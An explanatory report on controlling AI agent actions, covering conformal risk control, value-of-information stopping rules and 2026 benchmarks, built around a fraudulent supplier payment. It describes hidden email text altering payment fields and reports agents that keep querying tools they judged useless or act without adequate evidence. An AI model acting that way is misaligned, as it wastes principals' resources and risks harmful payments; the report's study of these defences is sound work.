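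The company also could not easily check a claim of 99.95% reliability. It would need to watch about 6,000 payments with no failures to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate was below 0.05%. After 1,000 payments with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, six times the claimed rate.

Stated confidence can still help rank cases. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that three ways of prompting for confidence all produced scores above the actual success rate, but concluded that the scores are useful for ranking. Training can improve the ranking further. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded an agent when its confidence matched the outcome. In a text-based game, the agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, without succeeding less often, but it did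 not learn to tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one. Such training might help identify which kinds of invoice an agent handles badly, but be less helpful for judging how well it is handling a particular invoice.

### Setting the cut-off from past cases

*Conformal risk control* is a statistical method that turns such a ranking into a cut-off. It doesn't need the scores to be probabilities. It needs past cases with known outcomes, and a target α, the highest rate of harm that the company will accept. It works as follows:

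1. Collect n past actions like those the agent will propose, including some that a cautious system would have stopped.
2. Give each action a risk score, using a model that had no access to these cases in training.
3. Label each action as harmful or harmless.
4. For each possible cut-off, count the harmful actions that score at or below it. These are the ones the gate would have let through.
5. Choose the loosest cut-off for which (harmful actions allowed + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than α.
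6. From then on, let an action run only if its score is at or below the cut-off.

Suppose the company has 999 past cases and sets its target, α, at 1%. The number of harmful actions the cut-off allows, plus one, can be at most 1% of 1,000, which is 10, so the cut-off can allow at most 9 harmful actions in those cases. With a target of 0.05%, the company needs at least 1,999 past cases, because even a cut-off that allows no harmful actions gives 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of cases. With exactly 1,999 cases, the cut-off can't allow any harmful actions.

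The table shows how the choice might look, again using invented figures. In this example, 80 of the 999 proposed payments were harmful, counting duplicates and wrong amounts as well as frauds.

| Cut-off on the risk score | Payments allowed | Harmful payments allowed | (Harmful + 1)/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 150 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 0.10 | 240 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.20 | 300 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 0.30 | 420 | 16 | 1.7% |

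The method picks 0.20 from among these. The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next payment, which might be harmful. To see why the rule works, suppose the company could see the outcomes of all 1,000 payments, the 999 old ones and the new one, and chose the loosest cut-off that let at most ten harmful payments through. If the new payment is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that it is one of the harmful payments let through is at most 1%. The real cut-off is never looser than this imaginary one, because it is chosen as if the new payment were harmful and got through, so its risk is also at most 1%.

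A poor score does not break this guarantee, but it makes the gate stop more payments. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share that any such method must stop when the underlying rate of harm exceeds the target. For a yes-or-no label, it is (rate of harm − α)/(1 − α). With 8% harm and a 1% target, that is about 7% of payments. The gate in the table stops 70% because its score rates many harmless payments as riskier than harmful ones. Kotte advises first checking whether the target is feasible. A company that did this might decide to improve its score instead of arguing about α.

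### The last actions to get through

The loosest cut-off that meets the target allows as many actions as the target permits, whether or not they are worth the risk. In the table, moving the cut-off from 0.10 to 0.20 releases another 60 payments, four of them harmful. If each harmful payment costs $40,000, the company accepts an expected loss of nearly $2,700 per additional payment to avoid a $20 review.

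*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in a real experiment, which applied conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A trained model scores how risky each proposed action is on the current screen. Actions that score below a cut-off run, and the rest go to another model, which recommends asking the user, reconsidering or giving up. In a test on 1,075 held-out cases with a 5% target, the method chose a cut-off of 0.952 and allowed 89.95% of the actions. The harmful actions it allowed made up 2.42% of all cases, well within the target.

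A fixed cut-off of 0.9 allowed slightly fewer actions (89.02%) and less harm (1.86%). The looser cut-off let through ten more actions, six of them harmful. Feng and colleagues count the higher coverage in favour of their method, but few phone owners would accept six more harmful actions to get four more harmless ones.

The guarantee covers only actions that the gate lets through, so harm can still exceed the target if rejected actions run later. In another of Feng and colleagues' tests, which compared ways of handling rejected actions, harm at the same cut-off was 5.67%, above the target. The likely reason is that the model handling the rejected actions released some of them, since more actions ran in that test.

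Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, offer a remedy for the problem of the last few actions. They first find every cut-off that meets the target, then choose the one with the lowest total of measured harm and interventions. The user decides how heavily an intervention counts. The target becomes an upper limit, and this total determines how much of it to use. For the supplier payment, the company could use a stricter cut-off whenever the reviews were cheaper than the frauds.

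### Separate limits for the fields that matter

Hidden text in an email could change any field of a payment call. Changing the message to the supplier does little damage, but changing the account number sends the money to the attacker. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows how a single error limit for the whole call can miss this difference. In its data, fields that decide where an action goes, such as the recipient or the account, make up about 12% of all fields. If an attacker changed only those, a 1% limit across all fields could allow about 8% of those fields to be wrong (1% ÷ 0.12). On one benchmark with a 10% limit, the overall error rate was only 2.9%, yet the gate let through every one of these fields that an attacker had altered.

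Rahman and colleagues instead give each kind of field its own limit and cut-off. If a field scores above its cut-off, the system restores a trusted value, such as the account already on file, or else blocks the call or refers it to a person. They tested this on recorded runs of six models under attack, with a 1% limit for the fields that determine where an action goes. The share of these fields that an attacker had changed and the system had let through stayed between 0.0% and 0.3%. Each of four methods for calibrating a single cut-off exceeded the limit on at least one model, by as much as 20 percentage points.

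The agents completed much less useful work with this protection. With no defence, they completed 35.1% of tasks. With separate cut-offs, they completed 9.9% when the system rejected every suspicious call and 25.2% when it restored trusted values. The recorded agents could not try another approach after a call was blocked, so a live agent might do better.

Each separate limit also needs its own calibration data. The recordings contained at most 22 passwords and other credentials for calibration in any split. With 22 cases, the lowest possible target is 1/23, or about 4.3%, so Rahman and colleagues could not certify credentials at 1%. They pooled credentials with other high-risk fields, which gives a guarantee for the group but not for credentials alone. A company faces the same difficulty with its rarest and most dangerous actions, because it has few past cases of them.

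*CRC-Router* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets separate cut-offs for 14 possible findings on a chest X-ray, to decide whether to accept a model's judgement or pass it on for further review. The system estimates the risk of error from five models' predictions, including how far they disagree, and from how unusual the image is. The target was for accepted errors to make up no more than 5% of all judgements on each finding. On a public collection of about 112,000 X-rays, divided into training, calibration and test sets, the system accepted 91.3% of judgements. Accepted errors made up 3.9% of all judgements, compared with 9.2% if every judgement had been accepted.

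Thirteen of the 14 findings met the target, and pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, missed it at 5.9%. For four other findings the models' error rate was already below 5%, so the router accepted almost everything. Its rate of accepted errors for an enlarged heart stayed at 3.8%, compared with 1.1% to 1.5% for three simpler methods. The risk measure also counts a missed collapsed lung and a false alarm as equally bad, though doctors would not. A hospital could avoid that by weighting the two errors differently.

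Li and colleagues then attached the router to MedRAX, an existing agent for reading chest X-rays. When MedRAX's language model decided by itself what to escalate, 20.9% of all judgements in a second collection were accepted errors. The router reduced this to 4.6% and escalated slightly less. The average improvement is impressive, but the router still missed the target for three of the 12 findings, and for pneumonia it raised the rate of accepted errors from 1.4% to 6.3%.

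### What the average leaves out

The guarantee is an average over all cases, including those where the gate stopped the action. In the invented table, the gate released 9 harmful payments out of 999 proposed, which meets the 1% target. But it released only 300 payments in total, so 3% of those were harmful. Feng and colleagues write that a 1% target means at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. Their formula does not guarantee this, because it divides by all proposed actions.

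On the benchmark's 150 harmful tasks, harmful steps that ran made up 4.37% of all steps and 5.34% of the steps that ran. Adding 150 harmless tasks lowered the first figure to 2.19%, although the agent had handled the harmful tasks exactly as before. A vendor could make its product look safer in the same way, by including more easy cases. Labeling can also make a system look safer than it is. In this benchmark, a language model judged harm, and for two of the three kinds of harm it was instructed to answer "not harmful" when unsure.

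Some methods limit the share of errors among the cases where the system acts. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) does this at every point in a stream of cases, so that a good overall average cannot mask a period with too many errors. In one test on medical exam questions, the limit was 25% wrong among the answers given. A fixed cut-off finished at 24.0% but exceeded the limit at some point in 15 of 20 runs. The paper's method never exceeded it. With a limit of 30%, the method acted on 90.9% of the questions. A company that wanted the same assurance at 0.05% would need far more data.

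The guarantee also holds only on average over the samples of past cases that a company might have drawn. If few frauds in its sample happened to get low scores, the company would unknowingly choose too loose a cut-off. Rahman and colleagues give a stronger version that holds for at least 95% of samples. For a 1% limit, it requires about 300 cases with nothing harmful allowed, compared with 99 for the ordinary version. For a 0.05% limit, it requires about 6,000.

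Finally, the basic method counts all harmful actions equally, whatever their size. A wrongly paid $40 refund and a stolen $40,000 each count as one. To account for size, the company can replace the yes-or-no label with a loss between 0 and 1, such as the amount lost divided by the largest payment the agent may make. The same calculation works with this loss.

### When the future stops resembling the past

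The proof assumes that past and future cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Ordinary change can break this assumption, as when the company takes on foreign suppliers or the agent gets a new model. Fraudsters break it deliberately. If they notice that small invoices from long-standing suppliers get low risk scores, they will send small invoices in those suppliers' names. They can also send several versions, because only one has to score below the cut-off.

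The more the new cases differ from the old ones, the further harm can exceed the target. Rahman and colleagues use a standard bound in which the rate of harm is at most the target, α, plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any one event's probability between the old and new populations. If that distance were ten percentage points, the rate of harm could reach 11% with a 1% target. The bound is of little practical use against fraud, because nobody can measure how much a trick they haven't seen would change the population.

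Rahman and colleagues kept their cut-offs fixed and changed the attacks or the models. Separate cut-offs for each kind of field met a 2% limit in all eight new conditions. Fixed cut-offs for each kind of field also met the limit without conformal calibration, which suggests that most of the benefit came from separating the fields. Attackers who avoided copying their text word for word were harder to catch. With a single cut-off set on ordinary attacks, altered fields that got through made up an average of 4.8% of all the fields that decide where an action goes, and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating on the new attacks lowered the average to 0.04%, but with the weakest score the system blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields.

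Opoku and Banahene designed ToolChain-CRC for agents whose tools and sources change over time. It scores the whole run, because a final answer can look good but rest on the wrong document or a faulty tool. The score combines the risks of the steps, so three steps with a risk of 0.1 each give a score of 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. The system gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current one when it sets its cut-off.

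In Opoku and Banahene's most realistic test, an agent looked up passages and sometimes used a counting tool, and the tasks became much harder halfway through. The target was to let through failed runs amounting to at most 8% of all runs. After the change, a gate that checked only final answers let through failed runs amounting to 35.5% of all runs. ToolChain-CRC kept this to 5.5%, but mostly by intervening in 86.4% of runs. About two in five of the 13.6% it accepted had still failed somewhere. In another test with an 8% target, it intervened in 97.7% of runs. None of these tests used a commercial language model, and Opoku and Banahene say their guarantee is only approximate once conditions have changed.

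### Monitoring and recalibrating

Opoku and Banahene recommend watching several numbers besides the rate of harm. The *drift score* measures how far current runs are from the past runs used to set the cut-off. The *effective sample size* is how many past cases really support the cut-off after weighting. If 20 of 1,000 old cases carry nearly all the weight, the effective sample size is about 20, and the company shouldn't claim 1% risk on that basis. The *intervention rate* shows whether the gate is keeping harm low by stopping almost everything.

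They also describe an alarm that runs continuously. It starts at 1, rises when harm exceeds the target and falls when it doesn't. The system escalates if the alarm reaches 20. As long as harm stays within the target, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the alarm runs. Staff can therefore check it every day without causing more false alarms. Updating the alarm requires knowing which payments were harmful, and a company may learn this only weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money.

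Reweighting can deal with some changes before new labels arrive. Feng and colleagues weight their past cases by how often each phone app now appears. Similarly, if the share of foreign suppliers doubled, each past case from a foreign supplier could count twice. Feng and colleagues do not claim this restores the exact guarantee. Reweighting also can't help with a new kind of fraud, because there are no past cases of it to weight.

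Recalibration requires new cases with known outcomes, but the gate makes these harder to collect. The company eventually finds out about frauds it paid, but it may never learn whether a payment it stopped was genuine. Staff should therefore investigate a random sample of all proposed payments, both stopped and released, and use the results to set the next cut-off. They should repeat this on a schedule and whenever the agent's model, its tools or the scoring model changes. If the alarm goes off in the meantime, every payment should go to a person until there are enough new cases.

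A risk score should not replace the evidence requirements, because recalibration always comes after the first successful frauds of a new kind. A fraudster can learn to write emails that get a low risk score, but will still have trouble intercepting a phone call to the supplier.

### Who should choose the target

The company should choose α for the same reason it should set the threshold. A vendor that ships its product with α already set makes that choice for its customers, who may not notice. The vendor would help more by showing each customer how many of its past payments each target would have released, and how many of those were harmful. With X-rays, the patient is harmed by the worst errors but has no say in the target, so the hospital needs a named person who can defend the target.

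Percentages are easier to judge when converted into money. Suppose the company gets 500 requests a year like the one in the example. A target of 1% allows five harmful payments a year, which would cost $200,000. A target of 0.05% allows one every four years, at an average cost of $10,000 a year. Reviewing all 500 requests would also cost $10,000 a year, and would stop every fraud if the reviewers were always right. A gate that let through the full 0.05% would therefore save the company nothing compared with reviewing every request.

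The company would also need four years of requests to collect the 1,999 cases this target requires, and by then the oldest would be a poor guide to current fraud. For now, it should send every such payment to a reviewer. Conformal risk control suits frequent actions, such as small refunds, where a mistake does little harm and the company learns the outcome within days.

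## When to stop gathering evidence

The $20 review in the last section was always right, so no other check could improve on it, but few companies have such a reviewer. Suppose this company doesn't, and its agent can only pay the $40,000 invoice, hold it, or call the supplier's number on file for $15 and then decide. The agent needs a way to decide whether the call is worth making and, once someone has answered, whether to check anything else.

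*Before Agents Decide* (2026) distinguishes acting to reach a goal from acting to gain evidence. It describes agents' ability to judge whether they have adequate evidence, and which action would improve it, as less developed than their ability to search and call tools. One action can serve both purposes. A one-cent test payment to a supplier moves money, so it needs permission like any other payment, but its purpose is to find out whether the payment arrives.

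### What a check is worth

A check is worth making only if its result could change the decision and the expected saving exceeds the cost of checking. If the agent would hold the payment whatever the answer, it shouldn't call the supplier.

Without the call, the agent should hold the invoice, at an average cost of $196. The table shows the effect of the call on 1,000 invoices like this one, 980 genuine and 20 fraudulent.

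| Result of the call | Genuine | Fraudulent | Total cost of paying | Total cost of holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 931 | 1 | $40,000 | $186,200 |
| Failed | 49 | 19 | $760,000 | $9,800 |

The agent should pay after a passed call and hold after a failed one. The total loss is then $49,800, or $49.80 per invoice, so the call reduces the expected loss by $146.20. The agent should make the call if it costs less than that. If the call costs $15, the company saves $131.20 per invoice.

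*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) uses the standard names for these quantities. The *expected value of sample information* is the expected improvement from one realistic, imperfect observation, here $146.20. The *expected value of perfect information* is the expected improvement from learning the truth before deciding. An agent that knew which invoices were fraudulent would lose nothing, so perfect information is worth the full $196. No check can be worth more than that, so the agent can reject a $300 visit to the supplier's office without estimating how reliable the visit would be.

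*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) derives a similar rule for agents that rely on stored facts that may be false. If the agent would otherwise abstain, the value of a check is the probability of a favourable result multiplied by the amount that acting would then save compared with abstaining. For the invoice, 93.2% of calls pass. After a pass, paying costs an average of $42.92 and holding costs $199.79, so the call is worth 93.2% of the $156.87 difference, which is again $146.20.

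The same paper proves that a check can become worthless when the possible loss is so large that the agent would not act whatever the result. In the table, one fraud passes the call, and holding is cheaper than paying only if that fraud would cost more than $186,200. If the invoice were for $200,000 and delay still cost $200, the agent would hold even after a passed call, so the call alone would waste $15. The company would need a better check, or several checks together. A perfect check has no such limit, and would be worth $196 for this invoice or for one of $4 million, because it would let the agent pay every genuine supplier without risk.

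### Medicine's version of the same choice

Doctors often have to choose between treating a patient, testing first and doing neither. In 1980, Pauker and Kassirer described this choice with two probabilities of disease. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* defines them as the points where a doctor would be indifferent between two options. At the *testing threshold*, testing is as good as doing neither, and at the *test-treatment threshold*, it is as good as treating at once. Testing makes sense only when the patient's probability of disease is between the two thresholds.

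The supplier call divides the agent's decision in the same way. With q again the chance of fraud, calling and following the result costs an average of

15 + 2,000q + 10(1 − q) = 25 + 1,990q

The $2,000 is 5% of a $40,000 fraud, and the $10 is 5% of the $200 cost of holding a genuine payment. Comparing this with the earlier costs of paying, 40,000q, and holding, 200(1 − q), gives two cut-offs:

- If the agent is less than 92.0% sure that the invoice is genuine, it should hold without calling.
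- If it is more than 99.93% sure, it should pay without calling.

Between these limits the agent should call. It starts out 98% sure, well inside the range. If it could not call, it should pay above about 99.5% and hold below that. A cheaper call would widen the range only slightly. Even if calls were free, the agent should not call below 91.3% or above 99.97%, because the result would not change what it did next.

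*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* gives a medical example. Where malaria is common and no test exists, fever alone can justify treating a child, because the disease may be fatal and treatment is fairly cheap. Once a rapid test is available, the doctor must first decide whether to use it. *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* applied Pauker and Kassirer's method to acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. It estimated a testing threshold of 2.0%, so an emergency patient at lower risk might skip the formal tests.

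Setting such thresholds is harder in medicine than in accounts, where most of the company's costs are in dollars. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how best to decide when to treat. The threshold depends on how ill the patient is and how much weight the doctor and patient give to each risk.

### How many checks are enough

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a method for deciding when to stop if evidence arrives one piece at a time. His *sequential probability ratio test* keeps a running score and stops when the score reaches one of two limits. For the supplier payment, it would work as follows:

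1. The company chooses the two error rates it will accept, for example paying 0.1% of fraudulent invoices and refusing 5% of genuine ones.
2. It converts these into limits. The upper limit is ln(0.95 ÷ 0.001) = 6.86, and the lower limit is ln(0.05 ÷ 0.999) = −2.99.
3. The score starts at 0.
4. After each check, the agent adds the logarithm of how much likelier the result is for a genuine invoice than for a fraudulent one. A pass adds ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 2.94, and a failure subtracts the same amount.
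5. The agent pays if the score reaches the upper limit, refuses if it reaches the lower one, and otherwise makes another check.

Two passes bring the score to 5.89, so the agent needs a third. A failure on the first check leaves the score at −2.94, just short of refusal. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer checks on average. These checks are informative enough to move the score in large steps, so it overshoots the limits and the real error rates are lower than the chosen ones. The agent would pay about 0.015% of fraudulent invoices and refuse about 0.3% of genuine ones.

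A Bayesian calculation, which starts from what the agent already believes, gives a different answer. The odds that the invoice is genuine start at 49 to 1. Paying becomes cheaper than holding once the odds exceed 200 to 1, the ratio of $40,000 to $200. One pass multiplies the odds by 19, to 931 to 1, which is enough to justify paying.

| Independent checks passed | Odds that the invoice is genuine | Wald's score | Expected loss if the agent pays |
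|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 to 1 | 0 | $800 |
| 1 | 931 to 1 | 2.94 | $43 |
| 2 | 17,689 to 1 | 5.89 | $2.26 |
| 3 | 336,091 to 1 | 8.83 | $0.12 |

The two methods disagree partly because Wald's score starts at 0 and does not account for 98% of these invoices being genuine. They also use different standards. The company chose its 0.1% limit without considering its costs, and the limit applies only to fraudulent invoices. One call lets through 5% of fraudulent invoices, which is fifty times the limit but only 0.1% of all invoices. If the company had accepted 5%, Wald's upper limit would have been 2.94 and one pass would have reached it. In *TRACE*, a proposed format for recording an AI system's reasoning, Chang and Chang (2026) recommend setting the two error rates based on the costs of the two errors.

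Ignoring the starting odds can be an advantage. If the share of fraudulent requests rose from 2% to 20%, one pass would bring the true odds to only 76 to 1, and an agent that still assumed 2% would pay when it should hold. Wald's limit on the share of frauds paid would still apply, because it doesn't depend on the number of frauds.

Reaching 200 to 1 shows that paying is better than holding, but not whether the agent should gather more evidence first. After one pass, paying carries an expected loss of $43. A second independent check of the same quality would reduce the expected cost by about $31, so it would be worth $15. After two passes, the expected loss is $2.26, so even perfect information would not be worth another $15. With these costs, the agent should stop after two passes if it can find a second independent check. Under the threshold alone it would stop after one pass, and under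 Wald's test with the chosen error rates it would stop after three.

Looking only one check ahead can also mislead the agent. Suppose the first call fails, which raises the chance of fraud to 28%. One more check appears worthless, because even a pass would only return the odds to 49 to 1 against fraud, and the agent would still hold. But two more passes would justify paying. If the agent made a second independent check, and a third only if the second passed, the expected cost would be about $67, including the checks, compared with $144 for holding at once.

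### Checks that rest on the same evidence

Multiplying the odds by 19 for every pass is valid only if the checks are independent, meaning that among genuine invoices, and separately among fraudulent ones, the result of one check does not affect the chance of passing another. If a colleague had updated the supplier file from the suspicious email, the file would match the email even if the email were forged. The match should therefore not change the odds or Wald's score, but a program that counted matches would include it.

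Partly shared evidence is harder to notice. Five of every 100 fraudulent changes pass the call. Suppose four of those five pass because the fraudster has replaced the phone number on file. Those four would also pass a second call to the same number, because it would reach the fraudster again. Two passes would then bring the odds to about 1,100 to 1 instead of 17,689 to 1. The second call would be worth nothing, because even if it failed, the odds would be about 235 to 1, still high enough to pay. The failure would more probably come from a confused clerk at the real supplier than from a fraudster. The company would do better to spend the second $15 on a check that doesn't depend on that phone number.

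Asking several language models has the same weakness. Chang and Chang describe panels of models as strongly correlated because their training texts overlap, even when the models come from different companies. Agreement among them should carry little weight unless it comes with new evidence that someone has checked. For example, if five models all accept the same forged email as genuine, that should not count as five separate checks.

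*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) applies Wald's test to debates between models. After each round, another model scores how far the debaters agree, and the debate stops when the accumulated scores cross a limit. The method treats the scores as independent given whether the debaters have really converged, but the paper acknowledges that this assumption is violated in practice. Even with independent scores, the test would show only that the models agreed, so someone would still have to ask the supplier whether it owns the account.

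### Stopping a search for documents or tools

Fletcher and Stevenson applied the value of information to people who read through ranked search results. Someone considering a patent application, for instance, needs to know whether an earlier document already describes the invention. One such document settles the matter, so the search can stop there. If the likeliest documents contain nothing, the reader becomes surer that nothing exists. The simplest of their rules continues only if

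chance that the next document matters × value of perfect information > cost of reading it

They tested the rules on 1,000 patent topics, half of which had a relevant earlier document. Reading one document cost a thousandth of the combined payoffs at stake. When the reader needed to be 80% sure before abandoning an application, the simplest rule required reading an average of 3.4 documents and led to the right decision 89.1% of the time. A conventional method, which aims to find a set share of all relevant documents, required reading 2,148 and always led to the right decision. With reading costs subtracted, the simplest rule scored 0.225 and the conventional method scored −1.898.

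Most of that gap comes from the assumed cost of reading. Leaving that cost out, perfect decisions were worth only about 0.02 more per application. The conventional method would therefore have been worth using only if each document had cost about a hundredth as much to read, which might well be possible for a program but not for a patent lawyer.

A second test used reviews of diagnostic studies, where many documents each contributed a little evidence. A rule that judged documents in batches generally did better than one that judged them one at a time, because one study might not change the decision but several together could. The agent faces the same difficulty after a failed call. When the decision-maker was willing to act on weak evidence, stopping after a fixed amount of reading did best.

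*Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to tools. Its method takes an existing system's ranking of the tools an agent might need for a task and decides how far down the list to go. A set of tools is worth 1 if it includes everything the task requires and 0 if anything is missing, minus a penalty for the tools' total cost. For past tasks, where the required tools are known, the researchers compare the value of stopping at each place in the list with the best value available from going further. They train a simple statistical model on these comparisons, giving more weight to mistakes that would lose more value.

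A relevance score alone isn't enough to make this decision. As a simplification, suppose each tool adds value separately, and one adds 0.5 and costs five units while another adds 0.3 and costs one. If each unit of cost cancels 0.2 of value, only the second tool is worth having, although the first has the higher score. Knowing that the current tools are 80% likely to be sufficient isn't enough either, because the next tool might be cheap and likely to supply what is missing, or expensive and useless.

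The evaluation covered 1,343 tasks from five domains. The new method scored 0.400 on the main set of 67 retail tasks, with equal tool costs. A rule that stopped once it predicted a high enough probability that the tools were sufficient scored 0.352. Using the best fixed number of tools scored 0.300, and a method with perfect knowledge of each task would have scored 0.513. Results elsewhere were mixed, and on 28 airline tasks with unequal costs, a simple cut-off on score divided by cost did slightly better than the new method.

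Those figures come from replaying past tasks. In live retail tests, the method gave the agent an average of 4.4 of the seven tools for reading information. The agent succeeded on 67% of tasks, compared with 58% when it had all seven. The difference was not statistically significant, and the test was too small to show that restricting tools does no harm. Removing a necessary tool did reduce success, from 67% with exactly the required tools to 24% with one of them missing.

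The method fixes the set of tools before the agent has seen any output from them. The company could use it to decide in advance whether a payment agent needs the ledger, the supplier file and the phone. But if the ledger then showed that someone had already paid the invoice, the agent would still make the planned phone call. To avoid unnecessary calls like this, the agent has to decide after each result whether to use another tool.

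### Agents that know a search is useless and continue anyway

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven agents would stop using a search tool that kept returning nothing useful. Most of the questions required facts from two documents. Each question had a collection of ten paragraphs, and the agent could take up to eight actions, including its final answer. The researchers made the search tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from other questions. In some runs the tool failed throughout, and in others it recovered after one, two or three failures, so giving up at the first bad result was not always right.

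At each step, the researchers asked the agent whether the latest result was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question could not affect the search. Where they recorded these judgements, the agents called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one without intervention. When the researchers made it answer, it was right on 114.

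The researchers then tried telling the agents more:

- Permission to answer from memory made one model stop earlier, but often before it had seen any real result.
- Stating the limit of eight actions made the three smaller models wait for the deadline, with 51–79% of their answers on a failing tool coming at the last action. When the limit doubled to 16, they waited for the sixteenth action and made about twice as many calls without getting more answers right.
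- Showing the three smaller models a running count of useless results did not make them stop because of it.

Explicitly telling agents in the prompt to stop after five useless results in a row helped only partly. Zhang and colleagues compared agents whose results had all seemed useless with agents at the same step whose latest result seemed useless but who had received a helpful one earlier. Agents that follow the rule should stop more often in the first group. Llama-3.1-8B stopped 9 percentage points more often and Qwen3-32B 8 points more often, but the other two open models tested did not follow the rule. When software enforced the rule by removing every option except answering, the difference was 33 to 37 points for all four models.

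Enforcing the stopping rule raised average success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the largest gain, from 50.1% to 59.8%. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that partly stopped on the evidence without help, but it still used its whole budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have applied. Its overall improvement under the rule was not statistically significant.

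Comparing only success rates would have missed much of this. One small model answered 32.8% correctly with a stated deadline and 23.7% with the enforced rule, because the deadline discouraged it from answering too early. Waiting for the deadline does no harm if calls are free, but it does if each call costs $15. The rule's threshold of five also suits this experiment, in which tools recovered after at most three failures. In an extra test where the tool recovered only after five, the rule lowered one model's success rate by 21 percentage points.

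The company could copy the enforced rule for its own agent but should change what happens at the end. In the experiment, the agent had to give its best guess, and a wrong guess was no worse than no answer. A payment agent that has run out of useful checks should lose its search tools and its ability to pay this invoice, so that it can only hold the payment or escalate.

Software can also make an agent stop too soon. *PRIME* (2026) put agents' conclusions through a gate that prevented every unsupported authorisation on 480 tasks. But the agents then tended to settle for weaker conclusions when more searching would have supported stronger ones. With a limit of 20 tool calls, one model scored 30.1 for useful, supported conclusions with the gate alone and 45.5 when the system also guided its search. Another model's score rose from 26.9 to 58.5, but the smallest model's rose only from 24.7 to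 26.1. A gate can reject a payment because no phone call was made, but the agent may still need help to see that it should call next. *When Knowledge Is Not Free* (2026), which tested an agent that paid different prices for different sources, also identifies judging whether the evidence is sufficient as a central bottleneck.

### When to defer

Sometimes no available check can settle the matter. Chang and Chang list four reasons to stop evaluating a claim:

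- The claim has enough support and no serious objection remains.
- It has failed a necessary test.
- More discussion is producing repetition or very little new evidence.
- Something essential is missing or unresolved, and the available information cannot fix it.

The last is a reason to *defer*. This may be missing evidence, an unanswered objection, evidence that cannot show what an action would cause, or disagreement about which values should decide. A useful deferral specifies what is missing and which new evidence would most reduce the uncertainty.

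Chang and Chang illustrate this with an invented example of a flood rescue. A forecasting model gives a boat a 92% chance of reaching four stranded residents through a northern channel, but its output also shows that the situation is far outside the conditions it can predict reliably. The system therefore holds the boat back, records that nobody has recently observed the channel, and requests a drone to inspect it. The drone finds debris, so the system rejects the northern route and sends the boat by a longer one that is known to be open. The example shows why a high probability is no use if the model behind it doesn't apply, though Chang and Chang have not yet tested whether their records improve such decisions.

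For the supplier payment, the agent should defer if nobody answers the number on file, or if the person who answers doesn't know about the change. Reading the email again would add nothing. The agent should hold the money and record that the supplier has not confirmed the new account and whom it tried to reach. The record should also give the next step and its date, here a call to the supplier's accounts manager on Monday, because late fees grow and a genuine supplier is still waiting for its $40,000. If the agent wrote only "insufficient evidence", the colleague who picked up the invoice would have to start again.

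## How well agents judge their own evidence

The rules for stopping depend on someone knowing what the agent has established and what it still lacks. If the agent could judge this reliably, the company could give it the ledger, the supplier file and a phone, and let it decide when it knew enough to pay. Several groups tested this judgement in 2026. Their results, nearly all from preprints about simulated tasks, suggest that a company should not yet rely on it for a $40,000 payment.

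### Judging an action and carrying one out

The most detailed results come from SafeActBench, which Lin and colleagues built to test whether agents' actions are supported by evidence. Its 656 cases cover six domains: customer service, engineering operations, legal and financial work, research assistance, smart homes and healthcare. Each case has a list of evidence requirements that the agent never sees, so the agent has to work out what it needs to know from the task and the tools it is given. A program then scores the run using fixed rules and no language model. It checks what the agent had established before each action, whether the action had the right target and details, and what the action changed. A run passes only if it meets every condition.

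The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They ran each model in two *harnesses*. A harness is the software that passes a model's tool calls to the tools and returns the results. One harness came from the model's own family, such as Claude Code for Claude, and the other, Inspect, was the same for all five models. Each of the ten combinations of model and harness attempted every case three times.

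| Type of case | Number of cases | Pass rate, lowest to highest combination |
|---|---|---|
| Static judgement of a proposed action | 86 | 77.9–97.7% |
| Investigate, then take no action | 175 | 34.3–72.6% |
| Investigate, then take one action | 131 | 31.3–61.1% |
| Several actions in a fixed sequence | 132 | 12.1–65.2% |
| Several actions with branching dependencies | 132 | 34.1–65.9% |

In the static cases, the agent only has to say whether to allow, block or defer an action. Most combinations of model and harness did this very well, but a good score was a poor guide to how well they would do the work themselves. GLM in its own harness, ZCode, tied for the highest static score, 97.7%, yet passed only 32.1% of the single-action cases.

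The static and interactive cases differ, so Lin and colleagues also gave three combinations the same 100 single-action cases in both forms. The agents were right 95–99% of the time when they were given complete evidence and a valid action to judge, but passed 28–52% of the cases when they had to find the evidence and carry out the action themselves.

The gap looks much smaller in a third comparison, which used equal numbers of actions to allow, block and defer, and supplied the proposed action in both forms. Static judgement was only 5 to 13 percentage points better for four of the six combinations with complete results. It was 22 points better for Claude in Inspect, partly because of badly formatted answers, and 10 points worse for GLM in Inspect. But this comparison scored only the final decision, so an agent could get full marks without finishing its investigation.

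### Acting too soon and stopping too soon

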